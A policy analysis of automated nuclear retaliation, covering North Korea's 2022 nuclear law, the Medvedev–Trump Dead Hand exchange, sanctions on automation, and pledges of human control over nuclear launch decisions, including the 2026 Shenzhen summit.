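The United States warned in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that any use of nuclear weapons by North Korea would mean the end of Kim's regime (quoted in The Korea Times, *Nuclear weapons law and Korea's conundrum*, 2026). The United States and South Korea also have a joint strategy with a response for each stage of a crisis. According to Lee (2022), they would deploy American bombers and missile submarines if the North threatened to use nuclear weapons, and announce a pre-emptive strike on its nuclear missile units if use were imminent.

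It is unclear whether the allies would target Kim before he had used nuclear weapons. Nam places attacks on the nuclear command in the punishment stage, after a nuclear strike. But *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report published by Lincoln Daily News, describes Kill Chain as also covering the North's command system. If Reuters is right, a Kill Chain attack on that system would meet Article 3's condition for an automatic strike. Reuters adds that the 2022 law allows a nuclear strike if the North detects an imminent attack on its leadership. Each side thus plans to fire first if it thinks the other is about to, and APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that these plans make it more likely that misperception will lead to nuclear use.

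### Does threatening Kim deter him?

Nam thinks North Korea's leaders have to understand that they would be finished as soon as they ordered a nuclear strike. RAND's *Deterrence of North Korean Limited Nuclear Attacks* (2023) explains that this might work because Kim's first aim is to keep his regime in power, which makes a threat to end it the strongest available. RAND finds it hard to imagine him risking that unless he already faced an internal rebellion.

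Critics reply that the threat frightens Kim into dangerous precautions. Park (2025) argues in a Quincy Institute brief that the allies should rely less on punishment and more on denial, meaning forces that would make an attack fail. This would ease Pyongyang's fear that the allies intend to destroy the regime. The Institute for the Study of War takes a harder line on North Korea but partly agrees, suggesting that Pyongyang may have turned to delegation to counter Kill Chain and the punishment plan.

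RAND's exception for a rebellion helps to explain the disagreement. The American warning deters Kim only while he thinks that holding fire will keep him alive. Suppose that in a quiet year he sees a 95 percent chance of surviving if he holds fire and, because of the warning, only a 5 percent chance if he uses nuclear weapons (the numbers are invented). If he comes to believe that missiles are about to hit his bunker, the first chance might fall to 10 percent, and a strike on the bases they would come from might raise the second to 15 percent. Using nuclear weapons would then look like the better gamble.

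The allies could therefore keep threatening to end the regime if it uses nuclear weapons, and drop any plan to attack its leaders before it does. They would lose the chance to stop a nuclear attack by killing the man about to order it. But if he has already delegated authority or issued a standing order, killing him may not stop the attack.

Delegating launch authority has mixed effects. If Kim trusts others to retaliate after his death, he has less reason to fire early. Yarynich made the same argument about Soviet leaders and Perimeter. According to the 2022 analysis, if the automatic model looks unreliable, Kim may feel he has to use his weapons before he loses them. But each extra person with launch authority could misjudge a situation.

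In October 2026 South Korean President Lee Jae Myung called the North's arsenal "weapons of last-resort defense". Choi objected in *Can North Korea's nukes really be called defensive?* that the 2022 law allows pre-emptive strikes and that the North has placed nuclear-capable rocket launchers near the front line. US intelligence also expected North Korea to use its weapons for coercion, according to an estimate that RAND cites. Both sides have a point, because a government that fears for its survival can also use its arsenal to extort concessions. The allies can address Kim's fear by promising not to attack him first, but they still need a way to resist his demands.

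### Countermeasures and a false report of Kim's death

Suppose an explosion shakes Pyongyang while communications are down, and North Korean officers hear that an American missile has killed Kim. In fact, he is alive in a bunker and nobody has attacked. The proposed countermeasures would have very different effects on what happens next.

**Missile defence** is the only option that could still help after a launch. It doesn't threaten Kim or depend on what his officers believe. Nam reports that a South Korean interceptor, the Cheongung-II, succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent, one shot at each of ten missiles would have only about a 35 percent chance of stopping them all. Two shots at each would raise that to about 90 percent if failures were independent, which they may not be. With 50 missiles and two shots at each, the chance would be about 60 percent. Nam wants a stockpile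 of 10,000 missiles, half of them interceptors, because the North has recently deployed 250 launchers with four tubes each.

A South Korean precision strike could turn a false report of Kim's death into a war. Officers preparing to avenge Kim would move and arm missiles, and South Korean sensors would detect the signs that Kill Chain is designed to act on. If South Korea then hit a command post, the strike would seem to confirm the rumour and would meet Article 3's condition for automatic nuclear retaliation. Limiting the first strikes to launchers would reduce this danger but not remove it, because officers who already believed Kim was dead would see the strikes as further proof. The South Korean president should at least be required to consider whether North Korea might be reacting to a mistake. If the missiles really are about to be launched, though, that delay could allow North Korea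 to destroy a city.

**Alliance planning** could help or hurt. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States and South Korea created a Nuclear Consultative Group and agreed on regular visits by American missile submarines (Lee, 2025). The group could decide now who would deny responsibility for an attack on Kim and how quickly. But the joint strategy calls for sending bombers and submarines when North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons, and North Korean officers who thought a war had begun would see their arrival as the next wave of the attack. The strategy needs an exception for a crisis that starts with a rumour.

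*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, July 2026), which estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, proposes going further, with nuclear sharing between the United States and South Korea, new technology and diplomacy at several levels. Sharing might reassure South Koreans that Washington would defend them, but it would not correct a false belief held in Pyongyang. If it meant basing American weapons in South Korea, those bases would also become urgent targets for North Korean officers who feared another strike.

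**Limits on targeting leaders** would give the officers a reason to doubt the rumour if they had heard of the limits and believed them. After the killing of Khamenei, they might not believe them. South Korea's record is also discouraging. Al Jazeera reports that a liberal government renamed the punishment plan "Overwhelming Response" in 2019 without substantially changing the forces behind it, and that a conservative government revived the emphasis on pre-emption and retaliation from 2022. A limit that outsiders can observe would be more convincing. For example, the allies could stop rehearsing attacks on the leadership or disband the unit that trains for them. They could still punish nuclear use with their missiles.

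The Korea Times article recommends that the two Koreas make binding, verifiable and reciprocal legal agreements instead of political pledges. Such an agreement might define which threats to leaders are unlawful. It would take years to negotiate and would not stop an officer from launching during a crisis, but it could make the promise harder for the next government in Seoul to abandon.

**Channels to Pyongyang** could directly correct a false belief that Kim is dead. APLN calls for political and military dialogue, but North Korea rejects talks with the South. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Pyongyang has been conditionally open to talks with the United States, so a denial would probably have to come from Washington, perhaps with China repeating it. The denial would also have to reach the nuclear command body, because officers who think Kim is dead would not be reassured by a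 line to his office. Kim is unlikely to allow his enemies direct contact with his generals, so the allies could instead broadcast the denial in Korean on open frequencies. Their officials should also refuse to speculate about his death. The errors of May 2026 spread after Seoul had already released the correct text, so publishing a correction may not stop a more dramatic story from spreading.

Kim could end the rumour by appearing on television, but he might stay underground if he feared a real attack. The allies would therefore need to keep their aircraft away from Pyongyang and avoid disrupting its communications until he had spoken to his officers.

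## The Medvedev–Trump exchange of 2025 and how to answer threats of automation

A government may also have to respond to a remark about automated retaliation that is not backed by law or official policy. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand during a quarrel on social media. Donald Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two submarines moved.

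### A week of posts

The quarrel began over Ukraine, after Trump gave Moscow 50 days to move towards a ceasefire and then cut the deadline to 10. Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, wrote that each new ultimatum was "a threat and a step towards war" with the United States, according to AP's *Trump Orders US Nuclear Subs Repositioned Over Statements from Dmitry Medvedev* (2025). Early on 31 July, Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words. Hours later, Medvedev replied that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", as DW (2025) translated it.

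Medvedev's remarks were much less than an automated threat. He named no line for Trump not to cross, and in the reported remarks he didn't claim that the system was switched on or could fire without a human. AP reports that some observers think he writes such posts to impress Putin and Russia's military hawks.

On Friday Trump posted that he had "ordered two Nuclear Submarines to be positioned in the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not tell reporters where the submarines were, but told the broadcaster Newsmax that they were moving "closer to Russia".

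The Kremlin first responded on 4 August. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that American submarines were always on combat duty and that Moscow saw no escalation, according to Meduza (2025). Keystone-SDA (2025) reported that he attributed Trump's order to emotion. Peskov also urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric, a rebuke that could apply to Medvedev as well as Trump.

### Whether any submarine moved

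Reports at the time don't establish that any submarine changed course. The US Navy and the Pentagon declined to comment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), which cited Reuters. Trump didn't specify whether he meant nuclear-armed submarines or ones that were only nuclear-powered. Security analysts quoted in Reuters' *Trump Orders Nuclear Submarines Moved After Russian ‘Provocative Statements’* called the order a rhetorical escalation but not necessarily a military one, since the United States already had submarines at sea that could strike Russia.

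Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks something probably did change, because an order could have raised the readiness of one or two missile submarines. Some of those on patrol are ready to fire at once, others stand by to replace them, and others are out of range of their main targets. He also thinks advisers helped to write Trump's post, because it gave Medvedev's correct title, which Trump didn't seem to know in a later interview. These inferences are reasonable, but he had no evidence that any submarine moved.

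Lavikainen considers the announcement a success. Bombers would have been easier to see, but he thinks they might have provoked a Russian response and a public outcry. An announcement about submarines carried less risk and signalled to Moscow that nuclear threats could bring a nuclear reply.

We can't tell from the outcome whether Lavikainen is right. Moscow's restraint would be evidence of deterrence only if Moscow would otherwise have done something more dangerous, and Medvedev had made no specific threat that Russia then failed to carry out. Lavikainen himself argues that Russia had no reason to react, because the change was small and Russia mainly wanted to detach the United States from the war in Ukraine. If so, Russia might have stayed just as calm had Trump said nothing.

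Trump could also have written the same post without moving any submarines, and Russia couldn't easily have checked. Outsiders can't inspect the system Medvedev had alluded to either. At most, Moscow learned that Trump would respond publicly to nuclear talk from a Russian official.

If the submarines did move closer, the signal risked encouraging Russia to rely on automation. Lavikainen notes that launching from nearby shortens the target's warning time. Russian leaders who feared a sudden attack on Moscow might respond by switching Perimeter on.

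### Five possible answers

A government that hears such a claim can ignore it, ask for clarification in private, publish intelligence that contradicts it, move forces visibly, or warn of consequences. Each response reaches several audiences, who may interpret it differently.

| Answer | What the rival may conclude | What the rival's public may conclude | What allies may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
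| Ignore the claim | It achieved nothing, or the target is afraid to discuss it | Very little, unless state media present silence as fear | The target is calm, or it has no plan |
| Ask in private | The target worries about accidents and is willing to talk | Nothing, unless someone leaks the exchange | The target is making a deal without them, if it hasn't told them |
| Publish intelligence | The target doubts the claim and may have a source inside | Its leaders are bluffing or have hidden a danger | The target has reasons for its judgement that they can examine |
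| Move forces | The target won't give way, or it is preparing to strike | The country needs the system after all | The target will defend them, perhaps by risking war on their territory |
| Name a cost | Automation has a price, if the target means it | Foreigners want to punish the country again | They will have to share the cost of enforcement |

Peskov's reply came close to ignoring Trump. Washington could have answered Medvedev the same way, by saying that Moscow has had some version of the Dead Hand for decades and that nothing had changed. Lavikainen argues that ignoring Russia's nuclear threats won't stop them, and could suggest that they might work at a critical moment. This is a good argument against ignoring a formal ultimatum, but a weaker one against dismissing a social media post.

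A private question takes little effort and could have been useful even in 2025. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, was about to travel to Moscow and could have asked whether Medvedev spoke for the government and whether the status of the system had changed. Russian officials could lie, leak the question as proof that Washington was frightened, or refuse to discuss it. In August 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official said that the two countries were not in contact on nuclear arms control or strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which cited the newspaper Kommersant.

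Publishing intelligence works best against a specific claim that the evidence can disprove, and Medvedev hadn't made one. If a leader announces that launch is automatic, evidence that a duty officer must still approve it might reassure the target's public and help its allies agree on a response. But the rival might hunt down the source or remove the officer, and a leader exposed as a bluffer may feel he has to order the strike himself.

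Moving forces is the hardest response to reverse. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, warned in August 2026 that one side in a regional war could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). A government that has to reassure its allies could send them air defences or troops, which don't shorten the warning time in the rival's capital.

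If a rival only alludes vaguely to an automated system, the best response is probably to say briefly in public that nothing has changed and to ask privately how the system works. If a head of state names a red line and claims that a machine will enforce it, the threatened state needs to respond more firmly. It would still have to ask how the system works, but it should also say publicly that the threat will not change its policy and remind the rival of any penalties it has already announced. These penalties are credible only if the government would want to impose them.

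### The 2018 warning about command systems

The United States warned in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, that it might respond to a non-nuclear attack on its command network with nuclear weapons. It said it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", but that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes the definition of such attacks, which covers attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities".

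Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, called this clarification "stabilizing" and said it would lower the risk of nuclear use by anyone, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). The argument has some force because an enemy that leaves American command systems alone is less likely to cause a panic in Washington.

Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, a commentary republished by the Carnegie Endowment, replied that the threat was disproportionate and therefore hard to believe. He agreed that the network was fragile, because once older systems had retired, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. He also conceded that a nuclear response would have some logic if these satellites had only nuclear functions, because an enemy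 would then have little reason to attack them except to prepare a nuclear strike.

But the warning satellites also help to intercept missiles with conventional warheads. If American defences were shooting down China's conventional missiles during a war in Asia, China might attack the satellites to get its missiles through, with no intention of using nuclear weapons and probably without killing anyone. The president would then have to either start a nuclear war over the satellites or hold back and make other American nuclear threats look doubtful.

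Acton instead proposes making the network harder to disable. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would be expensive, and wouldn't help operators tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carried. He suggests placing 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites built for other purposes, as the United States did with a communications system during the Cold War. Each would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many more of them.

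The United States has kept its general threat to use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, writes that the 2018 review and the Biden administration's 2022 review both allowed for such use. The 2022 review also set a goal of moving towards a declaration that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. In March 2026 Colby told senators that he planned no formal new review and called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). He and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed in August that the policy was unchanged.

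It is less clear whether the specific warning about command systems still applies, since neither man mentioned it in these reported remarks. Colby's praise for the 2018 policy suggests it does, and a cautious rival should assume so.

Automation would make a warning like this far more dangerous because a machine programmed to enforce the policy could not decide, as Acton's imagined president can, that a satellite isn't worth a nuclear war. A government that fears a rival might automate such a rule should therefore leave that rival's warning satellites alone where it can, as it would the rival's launch networks.

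### Sanctions for automating

Schwartz and Horowitz propose that states declare they will impose milder penalties, such as economic sanctions, if their intelligence indicates that another state is building an automated launch system. This threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one, and it could discourage a government before it has invested money and prestige in the project.

Russia and North Korea, the two states that come up most often in discussions of automation, are already under heavy sanctions. On 4 August 2026 the State Department restricted exports of arms and dual-use goods to several Russian state entities, including the entire Ground Forces, over suspected help to weapons programmes in Iran, North Korea or Syria. That leaves little more to cut off from the Russian military. The Arms Control Association reports that Moscow cited sanctions as an obstacle to talks on strategic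 issues, so further penalties could make limits on automation harder to negotiate.

A small model shows what new sanctions would have to achieve. Let S be the extra loss they would cause, d the chance that other governments impose them if a state builds the system, and f the chance that they impose them by mistake if it doesn't. The state expects to lose dS if it builds and fS if it refrains, so the threat deters it only if

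(d − f)S > B,

where B is the benefit it expects from automation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments demand strong proof, so that d is 0.25 and f is 0.02. A state that trades freely might lose 10 units from sanctions, which makes the left-hand side 2.3. A state that has already lost most of its trade might lose only 2, which makes the left-hand side 0.46. If automation is worth 1 unit to each state, the threat deters the first but not the second.

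Accepting weaker proof would not necessarily make up for this. If it raised d to 0.5 but f to 0.3, the left-hand side for the trading state would fall from 2.3 to 2.0. The sanctions would catch twice as many builders but deter slightly less, because a state would often face punishment even if it built nothing.

The proposal could therefore influence a state like China more than Russia, though sanctions on China would also hurt the countries imposing them. The prospect of relief may matter more to a state already under sanctions. Governments could make any future sanctions relief for Russia conditional on keeping a human in the launch process, which would give Moscow a reason not to automate.

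The greatest difficulty would be proving the automation, because outsiders couldn't tell from the visible hardware whether an officer still made the launch decision, as is the case with Perimeter. Accusers would need inside evidence that the system can issue a launch order without a person and that engineers have connected it to real weapons. Allies would also want to see that evidence before giving up trade.

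One way around this is to penalise the threat instead of the automated system. If a leader publicly tells another state to yield or a computer will fire, his statement is sufficient proof, and the penalty would be the same whether or not he was bluffing. The penalty should not apply to a government that merely discloses how it would retaliate, because other states are safer if they know what might trigger a launch. This rule would not have covered Medvedev's post, because he attached no demand to his mention of the Dead Hand.

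### How Colby's limited options might look to a rival

Changes in US nuclear plans could encourage other states to automate, even as Washington considers how to discourage them. On 5 August 2026 Colby told a Strategic Command conference in Omaha that the United States needed "rationally employable, limited options" that could help it manage escalation. He worried less about a surprise mass attack than about a regional war that spread after someone used a few nuclear weapons. *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the review will be secret and that Correll also wanted a variety of launchers, so that an opponent would be unsure what was in the region. Correll said this would make the opponent less willing to consider regional nuclear use.

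NBC News reported that the new strategy would emphasise shorter-range weapons for a regional war with China or Russia. Colby later denied wanting to emphasise such weapons more and said he expected no radical changes, according to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*, a Romanian report based on South Korea's Yonhap agency.

A suspicious rival would probably give more weight to Colby's earlier writing. In *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018), he argued that the United States needed the strategy and weapons "to fight a limited nuclear war and come out on top". A government that already fears early nuclear use could interpret the speech as a plan to use a few weapons first and count on the other side to stop. Short-range missiles near its borders would also leave its leaders less time to decide, and if they couldn't tell which launchers were nuclear, they might assume that all of them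 were. The designers of an automated system would have to decide in advance whether it should treat an unidentified missile as nuclear.

Other parts of the plan could make a rival feel safer. NBC also reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Colby said that neither the United States nor China would be able to "absolutely dominate" the other, which Liang describes as close to accepting that each is vulnerable to the other. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear losing its whole arsenal in a first strike. But the reassurance may not last, since Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense that Washington had only put off deciding whether to keep damage-limitation capabilities against Russia and China at once.

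Russia's public response is hard to interpret. On 30 August its ambassador-at-large, Andrey Belousov, accused the United States of seriously considering nuclear use in Europe. He based this on Washington's persistent requests to discuss Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons (Teslova, 2026, *Russia accuses US of viewing Europe as potential nuclear battlefield*). He may have been making a familiar argument against those talks, so the accusation is poor evidence that Colby's speech had alarmed Moscow.

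The Pentagon could still reduce the danger without dropping the review. By law, the administration must give Congress a summary of changes to its nuclear guidance 60 days before they take effect. When it does, it could say publicly that its limited options do not include attacks on a rival's leaders or nuclear command posts, and explain the changes privately to Moscow and Beijing. The president would lose some options in a war, and the rivals might not believe him. But a threat to troops or airfields gives a government much less reason to automate its retaliation than a threat to the people who would order it.

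## Pledges of human control, from 2022 to the Shenzhen summit of 2026

Besides threatening penalties for automation, a government can ask its rivals to promise that a person will always decide on nuclear use. Several nuclear-armed states have made such promises since 2022. None is legally binding, and they differ in how much of the launch process they cover. The most recent is an understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It has no agreed public text.

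### Promises before Shenzhen

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it covers the software used to detect an attack and explain it to a leader. The American Nuclear Posture Review of that year contained similar language, and Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

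Russia and China had joined the other three in a more general statement that January. In The White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), the five affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In TASS's Russian text, each state also promises to maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use. The statement doesn't mention AI, but a launch caused by a machine misinterpreting sensor data would surely be unintended, so other governments could remind Moscow and Beijing of that promise. Doing so would probably achieve little. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement, and within days Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces.

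KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China first accepted human control in November 2024, when Xi met Joe Biden in Lima. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, and the official Chinese summary made the same point. The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

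The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 in December 2025. According to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, the resolution calls for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. These states reportedly objected that its vague language could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru also says that the resolution prohibits AI from starting a strike by itself, but a General Assembly resolution on this subject is only a recommendation. The site's claim about the vote also needs caution because it doesn't distinguish votes against from abstentions. If the claim is right, the United States, Britain and France withheld support from a measure close to their own 2022 promise, so a vote is a poor guide to a government's policy on automation.

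The next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The members lost a chance to endorse human control together, but the failure isn't evidence that anyone opposed it, because a single objection on any subject can block the whole document.

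### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from a CNBC interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

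These formulas differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of route. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones, so Washington can hardly have meant the phrase that broadly. A nuclear strike would count as a major military action under any sensible definition, so the understanding probably covers it. But a person can be involved without deciding anything, as when an officer watches a screen while software orders a launch.

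The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That statement doesn't mention nuclear weapons or military decisions, and it describes what the two countries should do rather than what they had agreed to do. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, on a day when Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Chinese wording doesn't contradict Bessent, but it adds little support.

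VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. An administration account on X posted Bessent's words, but according to Frudd the White House didn't answer a request for more information. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

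Trump and Xi probably discussed human control and said they favoured it. It is much less certain that Xi accepted a commitment about military decisions, because the only detailed account comes from an American official who was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Other governments should treat the Lima statement as China's firmer commitment, since neither account of the Shenzhen meeting indicates that China has withdrawn it.

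| Promise | States | What humans should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint NPT paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions | Published policy |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching official summaries |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | No nuclear-armed state in favour, according to Pravda.Ru | Nuclear command systems | UN recommendation |
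| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | "Major military actions", according to Bessent | Remarks in an interview |

### The declaration with Putin

Later the same day Trump and Xi met Putin, and the three leaders issued a declaration with four points. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration doesn't mention AI, automation or human control. In *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, Ozimek (2026) reports that the American and Russian versions are similar, with the countries in a different order, and traces the line about nuclear war to a speech by Ronald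 Reagan in 1984 and a US-Soviet statement the year after.

Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, had reported that the three governments were discussing a human-control agreement on the sidelines of the summit. If they were, they either failed to finish it or chose not to publish it.

The declaration sets no date for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged it had no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times. But the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. That coordination gives American and Chinese officials a chance to ask Russia to accept the sentence Xi accepted in Lima.

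China might find it easier to discuss keeping a human in the launch decision than the size of its arsenal, because human control would not require it to give up any warheads. It has little reason to accept numerical limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

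### The states that have promised less

Russia joined the five-power statement of January 2022 and the Shenzhen declaration, but it is not a party to any of the promises in the table. In a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia and China also made a general call for nuclear-weapon states to build confidence and avoid dangerous miscalculations. Russia could probably sign the Lima sentence without changing Perimeter, if officers in the bunker still make the final decision. A refusal to sign would be only weak evidence that officers no longer make that decision, because Russia may prefer to keep its enemies guessing.

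North Korea has made none of these promises. Its 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation, and even if that means officers acting on a standing order, it is not a promise that someone will judge whether to retaliate.

India, Pakistan and Israel are not parties to the promises in the table either. India and Pakistan place their nuclear forces under collective bodies, so people presumably decide whether to use the weapons, but outsiders cannot learn from this anything about the software advising those people. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and could not describe how it controls them without giving up that policy. It could still endorse a general principle addressed to all states.

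Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states are also holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks as part of the treaty's review process, without the non-nuclear-weapon states. Russian and Chinese officials may admit problems in private that they would not mention at the United Nations. But the other members of the treaty can't hold the five to promises they haven't seen, and the format leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The five could keep their technical exchanges secret and publish whatever wording they agree on.

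### What the promises leave open

A state could keep the Lima promise and still automate most of its launch process. Software could judge whether an attack was under way, estimate its size and write the options, as long as the president chose one of them. The 2022 promise is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, though "involvement" in those actions might only mean monitoring the software.

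A determined government could stretch the Lima wording further by claiming that its leader decided to use nuclear weapons when he switched on an automatic system, and that the machine merely carried out his decision hours later. To close this loophole, a pledge would have to require a human decision after sensors report an attack.

Promises that mention only AI may also fail to cover simpler automation. The trigger that Viktor Surikov said he designed for Perimeter was a fixed rule connected to sensors, which few people would call AI, let alone super intelligence. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding might not cover it. The Lima sentence would, because it requires human control without naming the technology that might replace it. Neither limits predelegation, since a launch decision delegated to a lieutenant is still made by a human.

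Human control is hardest to maintain when a leader has only a few minutes to approve a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its adversaries, which would leave even less time to question the advice.

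Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a war, when the daily chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, an alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being real. A president who hears only that the software is "99 percent accurate" could easily treat the two alarms alike.

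The two results differ only because they start from different estimates of how likely an attack was before the alarm, and that estimate is a political judgement. If engineers build that estimate into the software, they have made much of the president's decision for him. He is in control only if he knows how often the system is wrong, has some evidence from outside it, and can refuse without the launch going ahead anyway. He also needs time, which he may not have if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. His control then depends mainly on whether his forces can survive an attack, so that he doesn't have to decide before it lands.

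### Why software is hard to inspect

Cold War treaties limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and launchers, but a rule that lets a computer send a launch order is not a physical object. Even if a state let its rival read the code, the inspectors would need to confirm that the real system was running that code, and engineers could change it an hour after the inspectors left.

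Digital fingerprints could solve part of this problem. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a whole program, and in practice any change to the program changes the number. Inspectors could record it on one visit and check it on the next to confirm that the program was the same, without reading the code. They would still have to establish what the program did, and they would learn nothing from the fingerprint about a second computer in another building.

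Perry World House thinks people often overstate the importance of rapid technical change, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. That is a good reply to the objection that any agreement would soon be out of date, but it does less to address the risk from a state that already has the sensors and command links and could cheat by changing just one instruction.

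### Measures short of full verification

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments can choose from several partial measures, each of which would give inspectors something to observe.

| Measure | What an inspector could see | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Whether published doctrine uses the agreed terms | Secret orders that depart from it |
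| Exchanges on testing and failures | Test methods and the faults a state chooses to report | The worst faults, or a version that nobody has shown |
| Physical separation of launch systems | Cables and one-way links at declared sites | A radio link, or an undeclared site |
| Mandatory human steps | Keys, operators and a launch drill | A circuit that bypasses the keys |
| Domestic law | The published text and public hearings | A secret exception or emergency decree |

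The easiest measure is to agree on definitions. American and Chinese officials could start by agreeing that a nuclear launch is a "major military action" and that a human must order it, not just be involved. This would not stop cheating, but it would prevent honest disputes, and a government caught breaking the rule could no longer say it had understood the words differently.

Even governments that distrust each other could benefit from sharing information about testing, because every country within range of a rival's missiles benefits if that rival's warning software gives fewer false alarms. Perry World House notes that much of this technology has commercial origins, so some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to them without disclosing classified programmes. They could begin with failures in retired systems, such as the Soviet satellite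 false alarm of 1983, which sunlight probably caused. A state would probably say less about the system it uses today, because an enemy that knew the system's faults could learn how to deceive it.

Physical separation means keeping the computers that analyse intelligence away from the ones that can launch weapons. Pravda.Ru describes proposals in which intelligence reaches the command centre only through "data diodes", with human operators in between. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction. Inspectors could examine one and trace its cables without reading any secret data. But a diode that lets information into the command centre will let in false warnings as well as true ones. Preventing a mistaken launch therefore depends on the operator on the other side, who must have the authority to reject what arrives.

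The same proposals include mechanical two-key locks that require two people to operate. Software can't turn a metal key, so the lock is an obstacle to automated launch as long as the launch circuit runs through it. An inspector could watch a drill and follow the wiring at a silo. But the owner might have installed a switch elsewhere that completes the same circuit, or a receiver that accepts outside orders, as the Soviet Union did when it equipped its missiles to respond to Perimeter's command rockets. Military planners would also object that a missile that needs two people on site can't be launched once they are dead.

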